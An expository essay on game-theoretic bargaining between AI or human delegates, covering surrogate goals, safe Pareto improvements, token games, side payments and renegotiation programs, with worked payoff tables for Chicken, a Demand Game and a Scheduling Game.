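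Chicken has the same problem. Suppose the two firms make a crash less harmful, so that each gets -1 from it instead of -9. If their delegates still dare with probability 1/6, as in the original mixed equilibrium, each firm's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 2.89. But if the delegates take the milder crash into account, each dares half the time in the new mixed equilibrium, and each firm's expected payoff falls to 2. Both firms end up worse off than before because their delegates crash much more often.

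Oesterheld replied that he and others who work on surrogate goals already knew about this condition, and that it is sometimes easy to meet. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal immediately, the modified goals guide all its later decisions, and it has no more reason to be reckless with burned money than with its real interests. Two principals could also send lawyers to settle a dispute and pay them according to a version of the game in which the harmless outcomes count as harmful. The lawyers would know that the harm was imaginary, but they would still lose pay if they ignored it. Oesterheld admits that a principal could get round this by hiring a more aggressive lawyer, but he doubts that it is easy to tell which lawyers are aggressive.

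Timing matters for the same reason. DiGiovanni cites an example of Oesterheld's in which somebody plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years, knowing it will use surrogate goals. If this leads them to train their other systems differently in the meantime, they have already changed how they bargain. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Whoever sets the demands then has a stake in the threats those demands provoke.

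A commenter on Kovařík's post also replied that the merchant should make a stronger promise. Even if the caravan responds to toy weapons as it would to real ones, the merchant can still order it to resist both. So the merchant should first work out the best policy for a world with only real weapons, then commit to following it whatever weapons the bandits bring. The bandits should insist on this promise before they switch to toy weapons. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem, but he could not see how people would make such a promise, since it is hard to know what they would have done if surrogate goals did not exist. He thought it more realistic for very advanced AI systems.

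This seems the most serious objection, because an honest principal may not know whether it has become bolder. The three-step method partly answers it, since the other side could check that the model deciding whether to concede is unchanged and receives only ordinary threats. But that check would not show why the principal chose this model over a more cautious one.

Kovařík also asks why people don't already use surrogate goals, if they work. He suggests that perhaps they do, without noticing, when they shout at each other instead of fighting. He guesses there is a 75% chance that the approach will turn out to be a new description of informal methods people already have, with similar benefits and limits. The commenter explains it differently, saying that people find it hard to make credible commitments or to act as if they had different goals, and that modern societies have mostly dealt with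 threats by making them harder to issue. AI delegates might be better both at making credible commitments and at acting as if they had different goals.

### More threats, and threats with no harmless version

Even if Bob's delegate responds in the same way, Alice may make more threats once they are harmless. She might be reluctant to ruin someone's business but willing to burn her own money. Baumann notes that death threats are illegal, while a threat to make a platinum sphere might not be. In the earlier example, Bob loses $360 from each ordinary threat and $210 from each surrogate one, so the surrogate goal leaves him better off unless it increases the number of threats by more than about 71%.

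Bob can limit the increase by counting all of Alice's costs. If the adverts would also cost her $50 in legal risk and lost goodwill, his delegate should treat a threat to burn about $150, not $100, as the equivalent of the adverts. But these costs differ between threateners and change over time. For example, a new mining technique could make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a different surrogate goal for each set of circumstances, so that the real and surrogate threats always become easier or harder together, but he does not say how to construct such a rule.

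Some threats have no obvious harmless counterpart. The experiments avoided this because the team wrote each pair of threats together, and the target could only give in or refuse. A real target might run its own adverts to repair the damage, but it isn't clear what it should do if money is burned instead. A threat may also affect other people. In Baumann's example, an agent's relatives also want it to stay alive, so a death threat pressures the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere pressures only the agent. The threatener may therefore prefer the death threat. The relatives could adopt surrogate goals that overlap as their real ones do, but they would have to coordinate on an arbitrary choice, and some might do better by choosing differently.

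A surrogate goal also can't deflect harm that the other side wants for its own sake. The bandits would accept toy weapons because they gain nothing from injuring the merchant's guards, but not toy goods. Alice has no use for Bob's lost sales, so she can give up the adverts without losing anything she values. In Chicken, a firm dares partly to get the machines. B could make its delegate fear some harmless act as much as a crash, but A would still have to dare to win priority, and if B dared too, the crash would be real. To avoid that crash, both firms would have to change what their delegates do.

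## Safe Pareto improvements: changing the delegates' game so that no principal loses

Two principals can change what their delegates do without first agreeing on who should win. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how with their Demand Game, which assigns payoffs to the dispute over the oil-rich desert. Each country can send its military or only its leader, and can demand the desert or refrain. The first country chooses the row, and its payoff comes first in each cell.

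| | Demand, military | Refrain, military | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, military | -3, -3 | 2, 0 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| Refrain, military | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| Demand, leader | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries bring their military and demand the desert, they go to war and each gets -3. A country that brings its military can also invade one that has sent only its leader, which gives the invader 5 and the other country -5. Bringing the military therefore strictly dominates leaving it at home, so both delegates will bring it. This leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a milder version of Chicken.

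The parliaments can avoid the war by changing their instructions. Each tells its delegate to leave the military at home and choose only whether the leader demands the desert or refrains. If both leaders demand it, nobody fights and each country gets 1. But each delegate must treat that outcome as if it were worth -3, like a war, which gives both delegates a surrogate goal. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one, because otherwise either country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

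| What the delegates do | Original payoffs | Payoffs the delegates now play for | Payoffs the countries now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | -3, -3 | -3, -3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First refrains, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates play for the same payoffs as before, so they should demand or refrain exactly as they would have with armies behind them. If they do, neither country ever does worse, and each gains 4 points when both demand.

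### The definition and its two assumptions

Let Π(G) be the outcome that the delegates would reach in a game G, and let u give the principals' own payoffs. A new game G' is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if, with certainty and for every principal,

u(Π(G')) ≥ u(Π(G)).

The principals only have to know that the delegates' outcome in G' will be at least as good for everyone as the one they would have reached in G, not what either outcome is.

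To show this for the Demand Game, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such actions does not change how they play. They also assume that, once no dominated actions remain, delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can pair up their actions so that each player's payoff v in one game becomes mv + b in the other, with m above zero. The numbers m and b can differ between players but not between outcomes. This rescaling is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it leaves a player's preferences unchanged, even between gambles.

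Each assumption gives an outcome correspondence, a rule that links the outcomes of one game to those of another. In the Demand Game, the first assumption links the full game to the version in which both sides bring armies, and the second links that version to the one with leaders only. Together they link a war in the original game to a clash of leaders in the new one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a new game is an SPI on the original exactly when an outcome correspondence holds between them and never links an original outcome to one that is worse for any principal.

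Some games are isomorphic to themselves in several ways. In rock-paper-scissors, renaming rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves the payoffs unchanged. Delegates can't follow that renaming, since one that played rock would also have to play paper in the same game. The second assumption therefore requires only that some isomorphism describes their play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that all isomorphisms between two games have the same effect on payoffs, so the principals don't need to know which one it is.

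Oesterheld and Conitzer also sketch delegates that would satisfy both assumptions. Each delegate has a book with one page for every kind of game that has no dominated actions. Before playing, it deletes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches the remaining game and takes the action recommended there. Isomorphic games lead to the same page, so the delegate plays them alike. The two books may recommend incompatible actions, so the delegates may go to war in the original game, but the new instructions are still safe.

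### No forecast of play and no agreed split

Neither parliament has to predict what the delegates will do. Suppose one parliament expects the mixed equilibrium of the military game, in which each delegate demands with probability 1/4. It then expects 0.75 from the original instructions and 1 from the new ones. If it instead thinks war is 50% likely, it expects to gain 2 points from the new instructions. If it thinks war is impossible, it expects the same payoff from both sets of instructions.

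The countries also don't have to agree on a fair split. A country confident of winning the desert would refuse a coin toss, just as a confident firm would in Chicken. It can still accept the new instructions, because they keep its full chance of getting 2. An equally confident opponent can accept them for the same reason. The new instructions also preserve any advantage one side already had, so a country whose delegate is timid will still lose the desert, and gains only when there would have been a war.

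The same reasoning can guide a third party. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone who must choose which game two friends will play but can't predict how they would play any of them. The chooser can still prefer one game to another if it gives a better outcome under every way of playing that fits the assumptions. In one example, every payoff x becomes 2x + 4. This raises any payoff above -4, but it would not be safe in the firms' Chicken, where it would lower the crash payoff from -9 to -14.

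### Safe improvements by one side

Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral SPI. In their example, two robots share a resource, and each also chooses between two projects. A's robot can steal from the resource or refrain. B's robot can control access tightly, which slows both robots down, or allow free access. Stealing is always better for A, so B's robot controls access tightly.

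A wants to promise not to steal so that B's robot can relax its controls. But the robots also have to coordinate on a project, and the promise must not affect how they coordinate. The table shows the payoffs for each combination of projects, with A's payoff first.

| A's project and B's project | Theft and tight control | No theft and free access | What A's robot is told to value |
|---|---|---|---|
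| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

A therefore forbids theft and tells its robot to value the four outcomes as before. B's payoffs each rise by exactly 1, so B's robot needs no new instructions. The robots should choose the same projects as they would have without these changes, and both owners gain whichever projects they choose. If A had only forbidden theft, its robot would have valued the two mismatches at 3 and 2 instead of 1 each. That would have changed the game's structure, and the robot might have chosen a different project.

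Finding an SPI can be difficult in large games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one, using only their two assumptions, is NP-complete, even with two players. A computer can quickly check a proposed SPI, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. Deleting dominated actions is easy. It is harder to match each remaining action with one of the original actions so that every combination is at least as good for both principals, because the number of possible matchings grows very fast with the number of actions. If only a few actions remain, a computer can try every matching.

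### Will delegates play the harmless version in the same way?

Under the second assumption, only a game's payoffs affect how the delegates play it. But people often coordinate on an option because of its name or setting, as Schelling stressed. For example, delegates might give way to the country whose army is closer to the desert, and would lose this cue if the armies stayed at home. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any relevant context should count as part of the game, so the principals would have to translate it along with the actions. They do not work out how to do this, and their results assume that no such context exists.

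Delegates may also become bolder because a clash of leaders is harmless, as Kovařík warned about surrogate goals. Suppose both delegates valued the clash at its true worth of 1. Demanding would then strictly dominate refraining, because it would earn 1 instead of 0 if the other delegate demanded, and 2 instead of 1 if the other refrained. Both would always demand, and each country would get 1. There would be no war, but a country that would otherwise have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2, so the change would no longer be safe. If only the first country's delegate valued the clash at 1, it would demand, the other would back down to avoid what it treats as a war, and the countries would get 2 and 0.

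Each parliament therefore has a reason to appoint a delegate that only pretends to fear the clash. Changing how human delegates are paid could make them really fear it, as in Oesterheld's lawyer example. But with AI delegates, each side would have to verify what the other's delegate values.

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the assumption about dominated actions becomes implausible if the delegates can make further commitments or play the game repeatedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, players who expect to meet again often cooperate.

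### Promises that others can check afterwards

To verify what a delegate values, the other side needs to see how it makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look instead for SPIs that rely on promises about actions, which others can check by watching what happens. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce such promises, and the principals could even play the new game themselves.

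The simplest of these promises is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a high, medium or low demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text. Bob can protect himself by insisting on a simple contract, but simple contracts are less flexible. If Alice publicly promises not to add loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. For every pair of demands, each of them then gets 1 point more than before, so they face the same bargaining problem with better payoffs. But with the published payoffs, Bob is indifferent between the two types of contract once the loopholes are gone, so the example also relies on him choosing the flexible one.

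In a token game, the two sides make a symbolic choice instead of the real one. Each side writes an action on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at the same time. They then carry out the outcome they agreed in advance for that pair of actions. That outcome may be a lottery, provided that both sides can see the random draw. The token game is an SPI if its expected payoffs are better than the original game's but have the same structure.

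Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that dispute a seaway newly free of ice. By default, each claims part of it, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets -10. Each country could also claim the whole seaway, but neither would, because that action is dominated. If both did, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first would get 8 and the second -1, for a total of 7 instead of 5.

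The countries can use these neglected outcomes to improve the game. If the first country gets the 8 with probability 2/3 and the second gets it with probability 1/3, their expected payoffs are 5 and 2, instead of 5 and 0. In the full token game, every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. Each country now gets 3.2 if both sides choose announcements and -4 if both choose navies. The countries produce the -4 by tossing a coin to decide whether they fight or both make announcements.

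In a token game, a clash still has to hurt the players, because their real payoffs must keep the original structure. In the Demand Game, only the delegates' payoffs have to keep it, so the countries can make a clash harmless for themselves. The advantage of a token game is that nobody has to fear something harmless, and a player who understands the game perfectly has no reason to become bolder.

### Side payments and burning utility

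In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later paper, which is also the source of the firms' Chicken payoffs, the players can adjust a token game in more ways. In the paper's "Chicken with Concede", firm B has a third action, which we can think of as withdrawing its job from the cluster. This gives A 8 and B 0 whatever A does. Conceding is dominated by swerving, which would give B 1 or 3, so B would never concede by default. But conceding produces a total of 8, which the firms can share through side payments.

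| Token choices | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the firms then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | -9, -9 | -2, -2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays it 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays it 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. As in the original game, a firm should swerve if it thinks the other is more than 1/6 likely to dare. If both play the mixed equilibrium, each now expects 3.83 instead of 2.67. Other changes would also be safe, such as adding 1 to every payoff. A firm that expected to dare successfully would prefer that change to the first, so the firms still have to choose between SPIs.

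Players can also burn utility, which means destroying part of their own payoff. This can preserve the game's structure. In one example, an SPI has to turn the payoffs (4, 0) into (5, 0). The players can't reach (5, 0) directly, but they can reach (5, 5), so they do that and the second player burns 5. If the second player kept the 5, it would have a new reason to aim for that outcome, and the players might no longer play as they would have in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has an SPI with burning but none with a plain token game, only one of the players can gain from the SPI with burning.

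### Why plain Chicken is harder to improve

These methods do not help the two firms in the original Chicken, where B has no option to concede. Both (5, 1) and (1, 5) are efficient, so a safe token game must leave those payoffs unchanged. For A, this means 5m + b = 5 and m + b = 1, so m = 1 and b = 0. All of A's payoffs therefore stay the same, including the -9 from a crash, and so do B's.

This is a case of a general result in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. If a two-player game still has two different efficient payoff pairs after dominated actions are removed, no token game can be an SPI on it. Burning utility doesn't change this, because it can't raise a payoff that is already efficient. Side payments don't help in plain Chicken either, because every outcome except the crash already has the largest possible total, 6.

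A small asymmetry can make side payments useful. Suppose A gets 6 instead of 5 when it dares alone. Only that outcome now has the largest total, 7. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a token game in which each of A's payoffs v becomes 0.8v + 1.2, so that a crash gives A -6 instead of -9. B's payoffs don't change, so B gains nothing from agreeing.

The firms can improve plain Chicken by selling a bet to an outsider. They play a token game of Chicken, but whatever they choose in it, they actually swerve and share the machines. They then make payments that leave each firm with the payoff the token choices would have given it in Chicken. If both token choices were Dare, each firm pays the outsider 12, which lowers its payoff from 3 to -9, and the outsider receives 24 in total.

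An outsider who expects the mixed equilibrium thinks both firms will dare 1 time in 36, so it would value the bet at 24/36, or 2/3. If it pays that price and the firms split the money, each of their payoffs rises by 1/3, so each firm expects 3 instead of 2.67. The firms gain from any positive price, however they play, while the outsider is taking an ordinary gamble. Two pairs of firms could also swap bets, so that nobody has to estimate probabilities.

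The scheme needs some safeguards. The firms must not make other commitments before the sale, because commitments that make a clash more likely could raise the price. The outsider profits from a clash, so it must have no way to influence how the firms play. The firms also should not learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the outsider thinks a clash is. Each firm must be able to pay 12, and must mind losing that amount as much as it would a crash.

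Changing the delegates' values helps much more. Oesterheld and Conitzer also let principals invent new token actions and choose separately what the delegates play for and what the principals actually get. In Chicken, the delegates would play for the usual payoffs, but if both chose Dare, the firms would share the machines and get 3 each. This avoids the limit on token games because only the delegates' payoffs have to keep their structure. Such an SPI exists whenever the delegates might reach an inefficient outcome, and a computer can find it quickly.

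Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this may not work in the traditional story of Chicken, where drivers win admiration by taking a real risk. The two firms don't have that problem because they want computing time, but they need delegates that try as hard to avoid an imaginary crash as a real one.

The firms can get the same result without altering anyone's values if both can prove what they would have done by default. They could then agree to share the machines whenever both would have dared. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that a player might be able to prove its default if, for example, everyone knows it will copy some public figure's strategy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in an earlier version of *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that agreements based on proven defaults are as powerful as Oesterheld and Conitzer's new token actions. But the agreement must not influence the defaults.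 If each firm could decide what to reveal after signing, it would always do better by revealing Dare.

| Change to plain Chicken | Each firm's payoff if both choose Dare | What the change relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Token game, even with burning or side payments | -9 | No such change is an SPI |
| Token game with a bet sold for 2/3 | -8.67 | A buyer who can't influence play |
| Altered values over new token actions | 3 | Delegates that fear a harmless clash |
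| Proof of default choices | 3 | Defaults that the agreement doesn't influence |

Even with new token actions, some changes that would raise both principals' average payoffs aren't safe. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the delegates may reach (4, 0) or (0, 4), while the principals could agree on (3, 3). If the delegates reach the first two outcomes equally often, each principal gets 2 on average and would gain a point from always taking (3, 3). But no SPI can guarantee (3, 3), because whichever principal would have got 4 would lose a point.

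### How often do safe improvements exist?

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. The last column of the table gives the average gain in the players' combined payoff, assuming that all outcomes that survive the removal of dominated actions are equally likely. A "single agreement" is one that is at least as good for both players as every surviving outcome.

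| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agreement | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Single agreement with side payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Altered values over existing actions | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Altered values with side payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with side payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with side payments do much better than the rest, but 71% of their SPIs can benefit only one player. The other player would lose nothing by agreeing, but would have no reason to agree either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tried a broader test of dominance, which removes an action if some random mixture of other actions always does better. This raised the share of games with an SPI by 11% to 54%, depending on the method.

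The figures show how often a suitable game exists, assuming that players treat isomorphic games alike. The experiment doesn't test that assumption. Real disputes also differ from games with random payoffs. A dispute over a fixed resource may have several efficient outcomes with the same total, as Chicken does, and side payments then achieve nothing. The experiment also leaves out bets with outsiders, which in theory almost always allow an SPI if someone will buy the bet.

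### Is better than the default good enough?

An SPI is better than telling the delegate to play the original game as well as it can. But a principal could give many other instructions, and one of them might be better than the SPI. Oesterheld calls this the justification gap.

In the Demand Game, for example, the first country could bind its delegate to demand the desert with its military whatever happens. If it thinks the other delegate will see this and give way with probability r, its expected payoff is 2r - 3(1 - r), or 5r - 3. If it expects 1 from the SPI, as it would in the mixed equilibrium, it does better to bind its delegate when r is above 80%. The country may therefore have no reason to choose the SPI, even though the SPI is better than the default.

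Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version of this objection for the two robots. A could bind its robot to work on project 2 without stealing. B's best response would be to allow free access and choose the same project, which would give A a payoff of 5. They answer that B may be committed to resisting tricks that leave it worse off, perhaps by a sense of fairness or a desire for retribution. B may also want a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas a reputation for going along with SPIs would usually help it.

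When both sides can commit, conditional instructions are another answer. Each country can tell its delegate to play the SPI if the other country's instructions match, and to demand with the military otherwise. A country that gives any other instructions then gets at most 0, and every outcome of the SPI gives it at least 0. More generally, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI can result from a program equilibrium if the default gives each player at least its punishment level. But like the folk theorems, this result allows many other equilibria, so it doesn't show that the countries will choose the SPI.

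A principal's ignorance might also close the gap. If a parliament can't estimate r and trusts its delegate more than any fixed demand it could write, the default is the best instruction it knows of, so an SPI on the default is better than everything else it has considered. This argument is weaker if the parliament has even a rough estimate of r, because it can then compare the SPI with a fixed demand and may prefer the demand.

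Such a parliament could first choose its bargaining policy and then make the conflict harmless, much as the commenter on Kovařík's post proposed for the merchant. If it wanted to bind its delegate to demand the desert, it would still do so, but it would send its leader instead of its army. The other country would lose nothing by accepting this, as long as the demand was no bolder than it would have been with armies. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé develop a similar idea for principals who do have beliefs about each other, using programs that first bargain as they otherwise would and then renegotiate a bad outcome.

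## Renegotiation between programs and the minimum payoff it secures

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' Scheduling Game, two AI assistants have to fix a time for their principals to meet. There are three slots, and the meeting happens only if both assistants choose the same one. Each principal has a different favourite slot, and the third suits both equally.

| What the assistants choose | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
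|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each principal submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a slot. As in the Chicken version of this example, the first principal expects to face either a rigid program or a flexible one. The rigid program is "always Slot 2". The flexible program chooses Slot 1 if the program it reads is "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. Submitting "always Slot 1" earns 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the rigid one, while "always Slot 2" earns 1 against either. The first principal should therefore submit "always Slot 1" if it thinks the flexible program is more than 1/3 likely.

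If the second principal reasons the same way about Slot 2, both submit rigid programs and miss the meeting.

Each principal chose the best program given its own beliefs, which makes the result a subjective equilibrium. If player i's beliefs are a probability distribution βi over the other player's programs, its program pi must maximise the expected value of ui(pi, pj) when pj follows βi. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a subjective equilibrium does not require each player to be right about what the other will do, so it allows for miscoordination.

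DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if a player's beliefs meet certain conditions, the player loses nothing by replacing whatever program they were going to submit with a version of it that can renegotiate. This is stronger than finding one subjective equilibrium in which the assistants avoid a clash, which would prove little because players can hold many different beliefs.

### How a renegotiation program works

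A renegotiation program has two parts. The default program is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted. The renegotiation function assigns to each outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players, and for some outcomes the replacement is better for at least one of them. In Chicken, for example, the function might replace the crash with (3, 3) and leave the other three outcomes alone. The program then runs as follows:

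1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default against the other program and stops.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It applies both programs' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions give the same replacement, it plays its part of the replacement.
5. If they differ, it plays its part of the original outcome.

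Suppose both assistants have rigid defaults, and both functions replace any mismatch with Slot 3. The defaults would choose Slots 1 and 2, so both programs switch to Slot 3 and each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

The replacement need not be a peaceful deal. In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two agents negotiate over which values to give a successor. One demands that its own values make up 50% of the successor's. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if the demands are incompatible, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. They could instead simulate the war and accept its result.

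Proposition 1 in the paper shows that if both players use the same renegotiation function, switching from default programs to renegotiation programs is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). This follows from the definitions, since the function never makes anyone worse off. The proposition does not show that each player would want to switch.

Proposition 2 addresses each player's incentive. Suppose A is deciding whether to add renegotiation to its default. There are three possibilities for B's program:

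- If B's program doesn't renegotiate, A's program runs its default, and A's payoff stays the same as long as B's program treats it as it would have treated the default alone.
- If B's program renegotiates but its function gives a different replacement, both sides play their defaults and A again gets the same payoff.
- If the replacements match, A does at least as well as before.

Adding renegotiation therefore never hurts A and may help. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player who is indifferent will choose to renegotiate.

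The proof assumes that A is certain B will not punish A's willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider punishment implausible because A's program treats an opponent that doesn't renegotiate exactly as its default would. But a program can punish renegotiation by accident. The flexible program in the Scheduling Game gives way only to the text "always Slot 1". If this rule is read literally, the program would not give way to a renegotiation program with "always Slot 1" as its default, because the text is different. The first principal would then get 0 instead of 3. To satisfy the assumption, the flexible program would have to recognise the default inside the longer program.

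### When each side wants a different improvement

Two firms that are both willing to renegotiate may still insist on different improvements. In Chicken, A's function might replace the crash with (5, 1) while B's replaces it with (1, 5). The replacements don't match, so the firms crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over territory. One will accept only a lottery that reflects each side's chance of winning the war, and the other only a fair coin toss.

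The firms can reduce the problem by each offering a set of replacements instead of just one. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, one that no other outcome there improves on for both firms. Suppose that after a crash A would accept any improvement that gives B at most 2, and B would accept any that gives A at most 2. The best outcome in the overlap is (2, 2), so they reach it without either having to guess exactly what the other would propose.

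The firms still have to use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing the rule creates no conflict of interest, because a firm that dislikes a rule can narrow its set to get the result it would have had under another. They compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language. The firms could still fail to agree on a rule, but neither would have a reason to hold out for a different one.

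### The Pareto meet minimum in Chicken

The efficient outcomes in Chicken run from (5, 1) to (1, 5), so the lowest payoff either firm gets in any of them is 1. The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) combines each firm's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which in Chicken gives (1, 1). The firms could reach it by leaving some of the machines idle, or by a lottery in which they share the machines with probability 5/6 and crash with probability 1/6. In the Scheduling Game, the PMM is the payoff from Slot 3.

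At the PMM, each firm gets 10 points more than it would in a crash. Their combined payoff rises from -18 to 2, and the maximum possible is 6. Each firm gets the same payoff as it would if it gave way completely to the other.

A fallback at this level doesn't reward a firm for refusing to concede. The table shows B's payoffs if A is certain to dare.

| Outcome after a clash | B also dares | B swerves |
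|---|---|---|
| Crash at (-9, -9) | -9 | 1 |
| Fallback to (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Fallback to (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Fallback to (3, 3) | 3 | 1 |

If B knows that A will dare, B does better by forcing a clash than by conceding when the fallback is (2, 2) or (3, 3), but gains nothing by doing so when it is (1, 1). If A might swerve, even a fallback of (1, 1) makes it safer for B to dare, and the theory needs further conditions to deal with that case.

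DiGiovanni and colleagues have each firm offer more than the single point (1, 1). After a clash, A offers every outcome in which B gets exactly 1 and A gets between 1 and 5, and B does the same with the roles reversed. They call these sets the firms' Pareto meet projections. The two sets share only (1, 1), but if B is also willing to accept (5, 1), A can still get 5.

A should not go further and offer (3, 3). If it did, a program B that would otherwise have accepted (5, 1) could remove (5, 1) from its own set and get 3 instead of 1, which would lower A's payoff from 5 to 3.

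### Offers that depend on the other program

A firm also has to be careful about when it offers the PMM. Suppose that against one version of B, A's original set already leads to (4, 0.5), a somewhat wasteful deal that favours A. If A adds (1, 1) to its set and B accepts that too, the selection rule may choose (1, 1), since neither outcome is better for both firms, and A would lose 3 points. Against another version of B, A's original set leads to no deal, and adding (1, 1) would prevent a crash.

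A can handle both versions by letting its offer depend on B's set. If there would otherwise be no deal, A adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (5, 1). If the deal would otherwise be (4, 0.5), A adds only outcomes that give B a payoff of 1 and A at least 4, which raises B's payoff without lowering A's.

Theorem 3 concerns programs that make conditional offers of this kind. Suppose some subjective equilibrium leaves at least one player with less than its PMM payoff. If each player adds its projection to its offers, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every player gets at least its PMM payoff. The proof again compares A's payoffs before and after the change:

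- If B's set contains none of the outcomes that A added, nothing changes.
- If B's set contains some of them and there was no deal before, A now gets a deal that is at least as good for it as the old outcome.
- If there was already a deal, every added outcome is at least as good for both firms. The selection rule then has to choose something at least as good for both as the old deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the rule has this property, which they call transitivity.

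The same reasoning applies to B, so the firms can reach the PMM without agreeing in advance on a particular improvement, provided each makes the larger offer when it expects the same payoff either way.

The theorem also requires each player to be certain of two things about the other side. The first is that a program that never renegotiates will treat a renegotiation program as it would treat that program's default. The second is that, if the player adds its projection, the other side's set will either stay the same or gain only outcomes from that projection. The second condition rules out a B that responds to A's more generous offer by withdrawing an outcome that A likes.

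The worse it is to give way, the less the guarantee is worth. If swerving alone gave a firm -8 instead of 1, the PMM would be (-8, -8), only one point better for each firm than the crash. The guarantee is most valuable when both sides would much rather accept any demand than fight, as in a nuclear standoff where both prefer surrender to annihilation.

### Why the guarantee can't be raised in general

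From (1, 1), both firms could gain 2 points by sharing the machines at (3, 3). But a firm with optimistic beliefs may have no reason to offer this. Suppose A is almost certain that B will accept (5, 1) after a clash. If A also offers (3, 3), the selection rule may choose it, and A would get 3 instead of 5. A therefore does best to offer B no more than 1. If B is equally optimistic about (1, 5), the two sets overlap only at outcomes where neither firm gets more than 1, so they end up at (1, 1).

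Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help, even if both firms must gain in every round. Suppose each firm thinks it can get a final deal worth almost 5 to itself by making a series of tiny concessions. Each might then raise its cap on the other's payoff by only 0.01 in each of ten rounds, so that they finish at (1.1, 1.1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, some beliefs that satisfy the conditions of Theorem 3 leave both players arbitrarily close to the PMM. Their proof covers games in which at most one player can get its best possible payoff. Other beliefs lead to better outcomes, so the PMM is only a minimum for what the players will get.

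*A Model of Pre-Game Communication* (Rabin, 1994) derives the same minimum for two players who know each other's payoffs and communicate for a long time before they play. Rabin shows that in every equilibrium each player gets at least the payoff of its worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. For A in Chicken, this is the equilibrium in which A swerves and B dares, which gives A a payoff of 1. He rejects the stronger claim that communication always leads to an efficient equilibrium.

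Rabin's result assumes that the players are in equilibrium. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, this means that they know each other's strategies, apart from any randomising, and the guarantee does not hold in a version of his model where they can be wrong about those strategies. The theorem for programs allows mistaken beliefs about what the other side will submit, but it requires that the programs can read each other and that neither player expects punishment.

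Yudkowsky's scheme of deliberately wasteful deals also leads to the PMM if both sides use it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that he did not prove that each side would choose to take part. Theorem 3 adds that proof.

### Can the other side exploit a guaranteed fallback?

Lukas Finnveden objected to the belief that B will not withdraw outcomes A likes. Under DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition, A adds its projection against any B that uses the same kind of program, however B bargains, so B can hold out at little risk.

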